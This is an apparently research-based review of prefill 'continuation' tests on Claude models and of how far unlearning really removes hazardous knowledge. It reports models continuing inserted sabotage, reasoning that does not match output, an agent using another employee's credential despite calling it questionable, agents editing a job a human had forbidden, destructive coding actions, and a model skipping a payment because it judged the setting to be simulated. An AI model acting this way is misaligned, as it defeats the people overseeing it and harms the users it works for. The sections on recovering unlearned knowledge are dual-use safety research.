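The last column shows the percentage of cases where the model continued the misconduct and its reasoning did not match its output, out of all cases where it continued. The testers take this mismatch as a sign of covert behavior. In June, AISI counted only cases where the supplied history included reasoning. For models that continued 1% or 2% of the time, these percentages must be based on few cases.

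The April and June figures are not comparable. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% to 2%, but the April testers had unreleased checkpoints (copies saved during training), while in June AISI tested the released version and had new methods for making the scenarios realistic. Either change could explain the drop. Comparing models within the same month is fairer, and in both months the newest Mythos model was the most likely to continue.

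Anthropic was "disappointed" by the April result but considered it a fairly narrow weakness, because Mythos Preview had become less likely to continue prefills aimed at ordinary misuse. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's greater tendency to continue misconduct was neither fully novel nor actively dangerous.

AISI was also unsure what the result means for real use, but gave reasons to take it seriously. An agent might begin something harmful because the user's intentions are unclear at first, or a small violation might grow into a larger one. A misaligned copy of a model might also pass its transcript to other copies, which would then be partway through misconduct they had not started. AISI added that models that continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in other settings, but it did not know if this is so.

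Anthropic found a small example of inherited misconduct while monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5. A supervising agent told a second agent to edit a running job, although both had noted that a human had forbidden it. The second agent treated the instruction as approval. In a separate simulated task, Mythos 5 began the misconduct itself. After finding that a security rule blocked the tool it needed, it located another employee's access credential, noted that using it was "ethically questionable", asked itself whether it should be doing this, and used it anyway.

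The monitoring flagged attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and nearly all of these attempts were made to finish the user's task. A continuation test lets researchers study what a model does once misconduct has started without waiting for it to start, but they have to weigh the results against how rarely models start it.

### Before and after the first bad step

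In Anthropic's own automated audits, an investigator model probes the target model in simulated scenarios and can insert whole turns in the target's voice. A judge then scores how concerning the target's later behavior is. Anthropic calls the result "full-turn prefill susceptibility" to distinguish it from susceptibility to a prefill that supplies only the start of a turn, as in the tests on harmful requests. Since Claude Opus 4.6, outside users have generally been unable to supply an incomplete turn.

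On this measure, Mythos 5 was about as susceptible as Sonnet 4.6 and more susceptible than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's summary describes Mythos 5 as somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models, which agrees with AISI's result. This measure is broader than AISI's because it also covers misuse by people.

Newer models have not steadily improved. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable than Opus 4.5, but its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a minor regression from Sonnet 4.6. AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before its September release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

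In another group of tests, the transcript stops just before the misconduct. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which Claude models had acted destructively without permission, for example by deleting files or changing live databases. It cut each session just before the destructive act and let different models take up to eight further actions. These tests measure whether a model starts misconduct midway through a real task in which an earlier model did so.

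Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, and more likely than Opus 4.8. When it did, the damage tended to be wider than with either of the other models, such as to shared databases instead of local code. Anthropic still describes such behavior as rare in absolute terms, with 1% to 2% of sessions flagged.

Anthropic had already found that models behave more destructively when they continue their own old sessions, and attributes this to how the sessions are selected. Choosing sessions in which Opus 4.6 went wrong means choosing the situations most likely to make Opus 4.6 misbehave. For the Mythos 5 comparison, Anthropic used sessions from several models and averaged the results.

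In a fully simulated version, Mythos Preview took over a half-finished task that was hard to complete without side effects, under time pressure and with no human to ask. It acted destructively in 0.3% of cases, whereas in another test in the same card it continued 7% of the sabotage attempts it was given. The gap is consistent with safety training that works better before the first bad step than after it, but the tasks and kinds of misconduct differ too much for the comparison to establish this.

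### Detection and resistance

A model that stops may simply have recognized the supplied turns as foreign. Wang and colleagues studied this ability, which they call prefill awareness.

They measured detection and resistance. Detection is whether the model, when asked, correctly says the text was not its own. Resistance is whether the model moves back towards what it would normally have said, with or without commenting on where the text came from.

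Misconduct is a poor subject for this experiment, because a well-trained model should abandon it whether the model or someone else wrote the earlier text. Wang and colleagues therefore used trivial preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They prepared 1,527 questions with seven rewordings of each, and kept only those on which the model being tested made the same choice every time. They then inserted text that argued for the other choice. Safety training gives a model no reason to reject blockbuster games, so a model that returns to its usual answer is unlikely to be refusing.

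The inserted text could be a piece of reasoning, the opening of an answer or a complete earlier turn. With tampered reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced detection accuracy of 67.6% and a resistance rate of 48.6%. Balanced accuracy is

(share of inserted texts flagged + share of genuine texts accepted) / 2

so guessing scores 50%. Opus 4.5 never flagged a genuine text. Its score therefore means that it caught about 35% of the inserted ones, since (35.2 + 100) / 2 = 67.6. This is probably a low estimate of what it can detect, because Wang and colleagues made it answer without reasoning first. With the most effective questioning they tried, it caught 95%.

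Detection and resistance often came apart. Wang and colleagues report two of the four shares below, and the other two follow from the totals:

| Opus 4.5, tampered reasoning | Returned to its usual choice | Followed the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Said the text was not its own | 24% | 11% |
| Said the text was its own | 25% | 40% |

Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice in about 69% of the cases where it flagged the text as foreign and 38% of those where it did not. Recognizing foreign text may help a model resist it. Resisting the text could also make a model more likely to flag it, because the question about authorship came after the model had continued. A model that has just contradicted the earlier reasoning has a reason to doubt that it wrote that reasoning.

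In about half of the cases where a model resisted, it did not detect the insertion. When the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, the setup closest to the tests on agents, Opus 4.5 resisted without detecting the insertion in 28% of cases and detected it without resisting in only 4%.

Models seem to detect inserted text largely by its style, and to resist it largely because it argues against the choice they would usually make. In all eight models, the odds of resistance were between 6.5 and 32.4 times higher when the text argued against that choice than when it argued for it. Which choice the text argued for had much less effect on detection. Having another model reword the tampered reasoning greatly increased detection by Anthropic's models but had little consistent effect on resistance.

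This is some evidence that a low continuation rate reflects a real tendency to stop misconduct, since models can return to their settled preferences without noticing anything odd about the text. But a preference about games is very different from a decision to stop sabotage. The tampered reasoning given to Opus 4.5 was also only a visible imitation of the hidden reasoning it normally produces.

### Why the 88% figure is hard to interpret

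In 88% of Wang and colleagues' misconduct transcripts, Opus 4.5 correctly disowned the earlier turns, which had all been inserted. It might have recognized that it hadn't written them, or it might disown any misconduct, including its own.

Distinguishing these requires the false-positive rate, the share of the model's own misconduct that it would also disown. If that rate were 0%, balanced accuracy would be (88 + 100) / 2, or 94%. If it were 88%, balanced accuracy would be (88 + 12) / 2, or 50%, which is no better than chance. Wang and colleagues could not measure this rate because it is hard to get a model to produce egregious misconduct of its own.

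Results on harmless transcripts indicate that some of the apparent self-recognition comes from models taking credit for successful work and from flaws in how testers prepare transcripts. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work on a set of coding tasks, while GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful work than failed work. One software tool had left hidden formatting marks in some of the transcripts. Opus 4.5 cited these marks as evidence, and removing them changed how often models disowned the text.

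In a better-controlled comparison, 14 models read the same conversations, with some of the assistant's turns replaced. Several could identify the replaced turns when asked, and Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. When simply told to continue, models almost never mentioned the replacement. So if a model doesn't mention foreign text, a tester can't conclude that it failed to notice it.

Recognizing that the text is not its own is also different from recognizing that the scenario is a test. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 1.3% of AISI's continuation runs. But when asked, it could tell real usage data from a synthetic copy 84% of the time, more often than the other three models. It also continued sabotage the most, so its ability to spot tests did not make it behave better in this test. That ability might even have made continuing seem harmless. In a simulated business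 run by the company Andon Labs, Fable 5, which is the same underlying model, reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were part of the simulation.

### What the scores leave out about competence

Continuing is easier to interpret than stopping. Neither its judgment of the sabotage nor any suspicion about the transcript stopped Mythos 5, so suppression of misconduct already under way was weak in that context. Opus 4.8 may have stopped because this suppression was stronger, or because it recognized that the earlier actions were not its own.

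Neither outcome measures how well the model can complete the sabotage. A model that stops may be fully able to finish. The grader records whether the model tries to continue, so a clumsy attempt can count as much as a skillful one. The supplied history also already includes the choice of target and the first steps, so the model doesn't have to do either itself.

In June, Mythos 5 continued sabotage seven times as often as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic found the two models broadly comparable in the abilities needed to evade its safeguards. On tests such as SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5 was generally worse at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning. Mythos 5 therefore probably continued more often because it was more willing to, rather than because it was more capable.

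## Does unlearning erase knowledge or make it hard to reach?

Common unlearning methods mostly make knowledge hard to reach. After unlearning, a model may do little better than guessing on questions about a hazardous subject, then regain much of its accuracy after a change that adds no information about it. But the recovery is often partial, and it looks smaller when the model has to explain its answers as well as choose them in a multiple-choice test.

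### Running the training backwards

Gradient ascent tries to reverse ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set, which means minimizing

L_GA = average of log p(y | x)

over that set, where x is a question, y is the answer to forget and p is the probability the model gives to that answer.

This objective has no natural stopping point, because log p keeps falling without limit as p approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) shows that the push against an answer can stay about as strong after the model has stopped giving it. In the paper's tests, the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and it produced gibberish, a failure the paper calls catastrophic collapse. Researchers often add ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage, a combination called gradient difference.

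Negative preference optimization (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. Its loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log[1 + (p/p₀)^β]

where p₀ is the probability the original model gave to the answer and β is a positive constant. The resulting update is the gradient ascent update for each answer, multiplied by

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

This weight starts at 1. If β is 1 and the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the weight is about 0.02, so training has little further effect on that answer. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

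They also compared the methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. When Llama-2-7B-Chat had to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed their test of forgetting and kept most of the model's usefulness. The model answered questions about the forgotten authors with fluent but false sentences. To pass, its outputs had to be statistically indistinguishable from those of a model trained without those authors. This is a sensible test of behavior, but Lee and colleagues' experiment with English and Korean showed that models with matching outputs can still differ greatly in how fast they relearn.

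There is also evidence that gradient ascent teaches a model to recognize the forget set. *SoK* describes an experiment in which researchers compared a model's activations for fictitious authors it had to forget, authors it had to retain and authors it had never seen. After unlearning, the activations for never-seen authors still resembled those for retained authors, but the activations for forgotten authors differed from both. If the model had lost all trace of the forgotten authors, their activations should have resembled those for never-seen authors. The model also did worse on an ordinary question when it was placed next to a question about a forgotten author. *SoK* concludes that the forgotten material works as a signal to behave as if ignorant.

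### Scrambling the activations

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, acts on activations instead of answers. At one chosen layer, it minimizes

L = ‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h is the activations of the model in training, h₀ is those of the original model, x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set. The vector u has length 1 and points in a random direction, which stays fixed throughout training. The constant c sets the size of the target, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets. Training therefore pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, while holding those for other text where they were.

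The method comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Their early version, CUT, used a target with some meaning, the difference between the activations for a prompt describing a novice and one describing an expert. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that other targets give the model side behaviors that a researcher can control. It also acknowledges that its own variants of the method may only mask knowledge.

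Li and colleagues also created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the test that most of this research uses. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes a version with 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, so random guessing would score 25% on average. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or forms part of the hazardous material. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Two models were each about as accurate on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the more sensitive ones.

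CUT lowered the WMDP biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% and its WMDP cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They add that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a plan.

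A low score is evidence of missing knowledge only if the model is answering as well as it can. Li and colleagues checked this by training probes to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They took this result as evidence that CUT does more than hide the information.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found a simpler explanation for much of the effect. In a version of Zephyr-7B trained with RMU, activations on hazardous prompts grew suddenly at the layer the training had targeted, as if the model were adding a large random vector. Erasing the direction of that vector made the model's writing mostly coherent again and recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Erasing a direction doesn't add knowledge, so the model must still have had much of it.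 The earlier probes may have missed this knowledge because they read activations that the training had already scrambled.

The rest of the accuracy did not return. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that RMU repurposed neurons that had helped produce hazardous answers, which would be real damage, but their preliminary test was inconclusive. One of the WMDP researchers commented on the post that they were no longer sure RMU should count as unlearning and that "circuit breaking" might be a better description.

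RMU holds up better against people who can only send prompts. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods with reworded questions. Rewording made little difference to RMU, but one kind of rewording raised the accuracy of a model treated with another method, ELM, from about 30% to 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5%. These results support the claim that RMU's disruption is hard to avoid by rewording. Jang and colleagues go further and conclude that RMU removes knowledge more robustly, but erasing one direction had already brought much of the knowledge back.

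Jang and colleagues also found that only 40% of the RMU model's responses were one of the four answer letters. Those responses were right about 40% of the time, and the researchers scored every other response at 25%, the rate expected from guessing. This gives an overall score of about 31% (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25%). A model that still knows some of the answers can therefore score near chance because it often fails to give one.

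Other work reaches similar conclusions. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when developers compress a model by storing its weights at 4-bit precision, which adds no knowledge either. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* extended TOFU to five languages and found that unlearning acted mainly in later layers, leaving the early layers that the languages share largely intact. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) still describes lower WMDP accuracy as "stronger forgetting".

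### Six unlearned versions of one model

If unlearning hides knowledge, it could do so through the refusal mechanism. The August 2026 LessWrong post cited earlier for its example of a 57% recovered gap reports three tests of this idea on six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each treated with a different method to unlearn hazardous biology.

The methods were RMU, NPO, gradient difference, IDK-AP (which trains a model to say it doesn't know), and variants of RMU and NPO called ILU, which are designed to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions.

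The author first looked for a refusal direction in each version and checked that erasing it stopped refusals. Only the ILU version of RMU had a clean one. Erasing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but biology accuracy did not recover, and the 95% confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 percentage points.

The other versions were unsuitable for this test. Erasing the direction only partly reduced refusals in the RMU version. The IDK-AP version already complied with most harmful requests, and the remaining three produced text too garbled to interpret.

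Next, the author erased a direction tied to the unlearned biology, as Arditi and Chughtai had done with Zephyr. In the last test, the author fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems with no biology.

| Unlearning method | Biology after unlearning | After erasing the biology direction | After arithmetic fine-tuning | MMLU before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
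| RMU | 28.1% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 65.3%, 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | no confirmed recovery | 44.3% | 54.7%, 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3%, 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | no confirmed recovery | 54.1% | 24.9%, 54.7% |

(The starting scores come from the fine-tuning test. Those in the direction test differed by at most 0.3 points.)

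The ILU version of RMU gives the clearest result because the same model went through all three tests. Erasing its refusal direction recovered nothing, while erasing its biology direction recovered 61% of the gap. So in this model the knowledge was suppressed along the path rather than blocked by refusal, and a tester who only disabled refusal would have wrongly concluded that it was gone. The result depends on the unlearning method, however. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* describes knowledge returning after a refusal-like direction was removed from a model treated with a different method, LUNAR.

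Arithmetic fine-tuning recovered about 92% of the gap for plain RMU. The model can't have learned virology from word problems, and its MMLU score fell slightly, so general improvement doesn't explain the gain. General improvement probably does explain the gain for the gradient difference model, which scored 24.9% on MMLU, the same as guessing, until fine-tuning raised its score by almost 30 points. That model had lost far more than biology, and training on almost any coherent text might have repaired it.

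### A correct letter without a correct answer

WMDP scoring counts whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would write nonsense when asked to answer freely. Both NPO versions wrote nonsense, so their higher scores after the tests are hard to interpret as recovered knowledge.

The author erased the biology direction and examined a small sample of written answers. For the ILU version of RMU, the reasoning supported 47% of the choices that had become correct, close to the 40% already reported for plain RMU. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the choice, made no sense or didn't support it.

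Some of this incoherence existed before the direction was erased. On questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, their reasoning supported the choice only 63% and 60% of the time. The original Llama contradicted itself or wrote incoherently in about 7% of its answers. So unlearning had damaged the models' ability to explain even the answers they still got right, and erasing the direction did not fully repair it.

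If only 40% of plain RMU's regained accuracy had sound reasoning behind it, the share of the gap it recovered would fall from 57% to about 23%. This crude estimate assumes the small sample is representative, and it is a little harsh because the original model's reasoning wasn't perfect either. Still, multiple-choice accuracy can overstate recovered competence. Someone who wants help with a dangerous task needs a correct explanation, and a model that picks the right letter may be unable to give one.

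This forum post reports on a short course project. The project used one model with 8 billion parameters, one version of each method and one kind of unrelated training data, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for other models. The finding that fine-tuning restores RMU's multiple-choice scores is better supported, since the post cites several earlier studies with similar results.

### Neurons that learn to mask a fact

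Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, offer an account of how a model can stop giving an answer and keep the knowledge behind it. They measure the influence of each neuron on a correct answer as

A = h × ∂p/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the answer. A positive value means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means that it works against it.

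Suppose one neuron contributes +0.5 to an answer. Unlearning could reduce that contribution to zero, or it could leave that contribution unchanged and train another neuron to contribute −0.5. The output would be about the same either way, but in the second case, later training that disturbs the opposing neuron could bring the answer back. Yang and colleagues call neurons that take on this opposing role "spurious unlearning neurons".

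Researchers examined Llama-3.2-3B after it had unlearned facts about celebrities. For most of the methods tested, including gradient ascent and RMU, negative influence grew by more than positive influence shrank. This masking appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

A separate check also suggests that gradient difference leaves some knowledge in the model. Yang and colleagues read the model's intermediate layers to see whether they favored the correct answer over a random wrong one. A model without the fact should favor the correct answer about half the time. Over a run of later layers, this model did so only about 20% of the time. To be wrong that consistently, it must have had some information about which answer was right.

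Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to the unlearning loss:

L = L_unlearn + λ Σ ‖A_previous − A_current‖

The sum covers neurons with negative influence and compares each training step with the one before. The penalty discourages negative influence from growing, so training has to lower the answer's probability by weakening the neurons that support that answer. With SSIUU, the intermediate layers favored the correct answer about half the time, which is the desired result.

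Yang and colleagues then retrained the models on 10% of the forgotten facts and tested them on the others:

| Unlearning method | Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy after retraining | Qwen-2.5-3B, accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 52.6% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 27.8% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 23.3% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 4.8% |

Each question had three options, so guessing would score 33%. Every model started at 0% because the test used only questions that the model had answered wrongly after unlearning. A score below 33% therefore doesn't show that any facts returned. A second test retrained the models on ordinary instructions. Yang and colleagues report that most models recovered knowledge, but only two of the 14 results were above 33%.

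SSIUU was less successful on TOFU, where the models wrote out their answers and it reduced recovery but did not prevent it. After retraining, the overlap between Llama's answers and the correct ones rose from 17.8% to 31.8% with SSIUU and from 19.3% to 45.4% with gradient difference. Yang and colleagues did not give the same retraining to a model that had never learned the facts, so they can't show that SSIUU removes them. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of this kind add substantial new information to the model.

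### Can developers cut out a dual-use ability?

Even a method that really erased knowledge would face the objection that dangerous abilities, such as attacking software, share most of their parts with useful ones, such as defending it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) adds that a harmful ability can emerge from combining pieces of knowledge that are harmless on their own, in which case there may be no particular data to put in the forget set.

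Reasoning makes knowledge harder to erase. If facts A and B together imply a dangerous fact C, a model that has lost C but kept A and B may work it out again. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove A or B, weaken the model's reasoning in general, or train the model not to draw this one conclusion. The last option does the least damage, but it would probably suppress the knowledge rather than erase it. This argument suggests that unlearning suits isolated facts, such as a private person's address, much better than broad skills.

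Measured side effects support part of the objection. In Li and colleagues' tests, Zephyr's scores mostly held up in college biology and computer science but fell sharply in introductory virology and computer security, the legitimate subjects closest to the hazards. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "concept bleeding" and tries to limit it by first identifying the part of a model's activations that harmless science uses. CUT's retain set may also have contributed to the losses, because it consisted of general Wikipedia text and so did little to protect neighboring subjects.

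Removing knowledge can weaken other safeguards too. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that a model may not recognize a request involving a hazard it doesn't understand. Refusals also weakened in the six-version study, though perhaps for a different reason. The original Llama refused 98% of a standard set of harmful requests, and the IDK-AP version refused none.

Defenders of robust unlearning accept that a capable enough model might work out what it has lost. Lee and colleagues argue that this would still take effort, because reasoning about a field is harder without experience of it. The model would need longer chains of reasoning or outside tools, which give a monitor more chances to notice the attempt. Some details, such as the security arrangements at a particular data center, may be almost impossible to deduce. Lee and colleagues also expect a period in which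 models are dangerous enough to justify unlearning but cannot yet reconstruct what it removed.

This is a good reply to the claim that unlearning is pointless, but it means accepting that unlearning may only delay some misuse. The reply is strongest for specific details and weakest for general skills such as finding software flaws, where the useful and harmful versions are nearly the same. The point about monitoring also doesn't apply when a person runs a downloaded model at home, because no one is watching.

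Li and colleagues suggest avoiding the trade-off by giving the public an unlearned model and giving the original to approved users, such as security professionals and virologists. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for controlling access to the knowledge instead, because unlearning removes it regardless of who is asking or why. Anthropic's arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is close to this access-control approach. Anyone who stole their shared weights would have the full ability, while someone who stole only an unlearned model would first have to recover what it had lost. How much protection that gives depends on how hard the recovery is. For plain RMU, a round of training on arithmetic problems restored most of the multiple-choice score.

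## When fine-tuning brings an ability back, was it there all along?

An ability was probably there all along if the fine-tuning that brought it back could not have taught it. For example, training on arithmetic problems restored most of an unlearned model's biology score. Arithmetic problems contain no biology, so much of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. Most recovery tests, however, use training data closer to the forgotten material. When accuracy rises in those tests, the training may have revealed an ability the model still had, or it may have taught the model something new.

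### Revealing and teaching

The value of a recovery as evidence depends on the ratio

P(recovery | ability present) / P(recovery | ability absent)

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a round of training restores a hidden ability 90% of the time. If it also produces the same rise in performance in 60% of models that never had the ability, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5, and a recovery is weak evidence that the ability was there all along. If it does so in only 3% of them, the ratio is 30, and the evidence is much stronger. Researchers can't estimate either rate by applying unlearning to a single model and then retraining it. They need some models that they know have a hidden ability and others that they know lack it.

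Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy, loss curves and the number of training examples do not cleanly separate revealing from teaching. A hidden ability and an absent one can start from the same score, and training can raise both. They propose measuring how much generally useful information the model absorbs from the training data:

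EDL = Σ (lossᵢ − final loss)

Here lossᵢ is the loss on training example i just before the model trains on it, and the final loss is the trained model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. EDL stands for excess description length.

Suppose two models each train on 100 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end with a loss of 0.2 bits on new questions. The first model reaches 0.2 bits after a single example, so its EDL is 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100, so its EDL is about 90 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second needed about 50 times as much information from the data, as we would expect if training had to teach it the ability.

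This measure can also mislead. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can sometimes reveal much of an underlying rule, so a sudden jump can also occur when fine-tuning teaches a new ability, if the rule is simple. Learning the answer format also causes an early drop in loss that is unrelated to the ability. Their results so far are proofs and toy models.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

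Deeb and Roger reduced the risk that retraining would itself teach the model the facts they tested. They chose facts that can't be worked out from each other, such as the years of 20th-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't help a model date another, but if unlearning had given the model a general tendency to hide such facts, retraining on some could undo that tendency for all of them.

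Besides the events, they used academic questions from subjects with little overlap, WMDP questions and randomly generated birthdays. They had to filter WMDP because some of its questions rely on the same information and others test skills. Each test retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. The main model was Llama-3-8B, and the unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the facts the model was meant to keep fell by no more than 5%.

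For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Retraining the original too accounts for any general gain from practicing the question format. This recovery rate is far higher than guessing would give. If the original scored 80% (an invented figure), an unlearned model would score at least 70% after retraining, while a model that guessed would score 25%, a recovery rate of 31%.

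Retraining restored high accuracy on the years of events even after RMU was applied strongly enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%.

Deeb and Roger also tested the design on models whose knowledge they controlled. A model that had never seen the birthdays was retrained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In another test, they taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts were still in the weights. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining, about the same as the 82% on birthdays the model was supposed to keep.

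A failure to recover would be harder to interpret. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. The design also doesn't suit skills such as coding, because practicing one part of a skill does help with the rest.

### Facts added shortly before unlearning

The results were different for the birthdays, the only facts the model learned in a short fine-tuning phase just before unlearning. Recovery was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. That is close to what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays.

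Deeb and Roger suspect that late fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that unlearning can easily reverse. If so, a developer who tests an unlearning method only on facts taught this way could conclude that it removes knowledge, when it would only hide what the model learned in pretraining, including most hazardous knowledge.

The evidence comes from a single dataset, but it affects how to read several earlier results, because the fictitious authors in TOFU and the birthplaces in Kaleem's study were also added late in training. Invented facts are good for checking whether a test works, since a researcher can easily obtain a matching model that never learned them. However, removing them is weak evidence that an unlearning method will work on a real model.

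### How a recovery test can mislead

In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could improve a model's accuracy on facts it had never learned. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before the benchmark TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Training it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors significantly raised its accuracy on questions about others, even though the training questions didn't contain those answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU contains spurious correlations, patterns that help a model guess without knowing the facts. An unlearned model could therefore show the same rise even if the unlearning had worked perfectly.

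They also doubt tests that search for a prompt to bring knowledge back. In one such test, by Łucki and colleagues, the prompt raised accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 biology questions. Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so the correct answers amount to

1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits

Feng and colleagues estimate that the prompt could carry about 1,500 bits, enough to hold all the answers. But it may not have contained them, especially as Łucki and colleagues had built it from only a handful of questions. To test whether a prompt could supply answers, Feng and colleagues overtrained a small model on the test questions and used it to build a prompt, which raised the ordinary version's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This suggests that a prompt can supply some knowledge, although this one may also have brought out knowledge that the ordinary version already had.

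Whether an ability appears to return can also depend on how the test is scored. A tester can record either the answer letter or the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability. After fine-tuning, unlearned models recovered their original accuracy on WMDP biology when Feng and colleagues scored letters, but not when they scored text. The difference was largest for the unlearning method NPO. With an optimized prompt, accuracy was 53.9% when scored by letter and 26.3% when they checked the model's open-ended answers.

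These problems mostly make unlearning look worse than it is, but a test can also make it look better. Recovery was slower when the retraining data had a different format from the unlearning data, even if both contained the same information. A tester who doesn't know how a developer did the unlearning may therefore see little recovery and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

Feng and colleagues propose two principles for designing a test. The first, "minimal information injection", is that the test should add as little information to the model as possible. The second, "downstream task awareness", is that it should cover the ways people will use the model, including asking for written answers.

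Many of the earlier findings satisfy the principle of minimal injection. Erasing a direction adds no facts about biology, and neither does training on arithmetic. Feng and colleagues cite a result from Łucki and colleagues in which five examples from the retain set raised an RMU model's biology accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, against 64.4% originally. Those five examples restored 94% of the lost accuracy, but they can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. The 88% result from Deeb and Roger also holds up fairly well, though birthdays were the only facts for which they ran the check with a model that had never learned them. Yang and colleagues' result from retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts is less secure, because they had no such model for comparison.

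Most of these findings rely on multiple-choice accuracy, which is a poor test of whether a model can use its knowledge in downstream tasks. In the study of six unlearned versions of Llama, the estimated recovery for RMU fell from 57% of the gap to about 23% when it was based on written answers. There is therefore strong evidence that unlearned models keep knowledge that helps them pick the right option, but it is less clear how much of it they can still put into words.

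### Retraining on text without the answer

Some evidence comes from written answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied "benign relearning", in which a model is retrained on text that is related to the forgotten material but does not contain the answers to the test questions.

One test used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn what it had learned about ten of TOFU's authors. The model was then retrained only on material that omitted any mention of one chosen book by each author. When the unlearning had been light, the model could produce the missing title in more than 70% of cases. One title was "Le Petit Sultan", which a model that had never seen it would be very unlikely to invent. The patterns that help with multiple-choice questions are also much less useful here, because the model has to write the title itself. The result is therefore better evidence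 of surviving knowledge than a similar rise in multiple-choice accuracy, even though the model learned these facts late in training.

Hu and colleagues found that retraining recovered less knowledge after more extensive unlearning. Longer retraining did not always recover more, and in the TOFU test success eventually fell as retraining continued. Testing after only one amount of retraining could therefore miss knowledge that would appear after a different amount.

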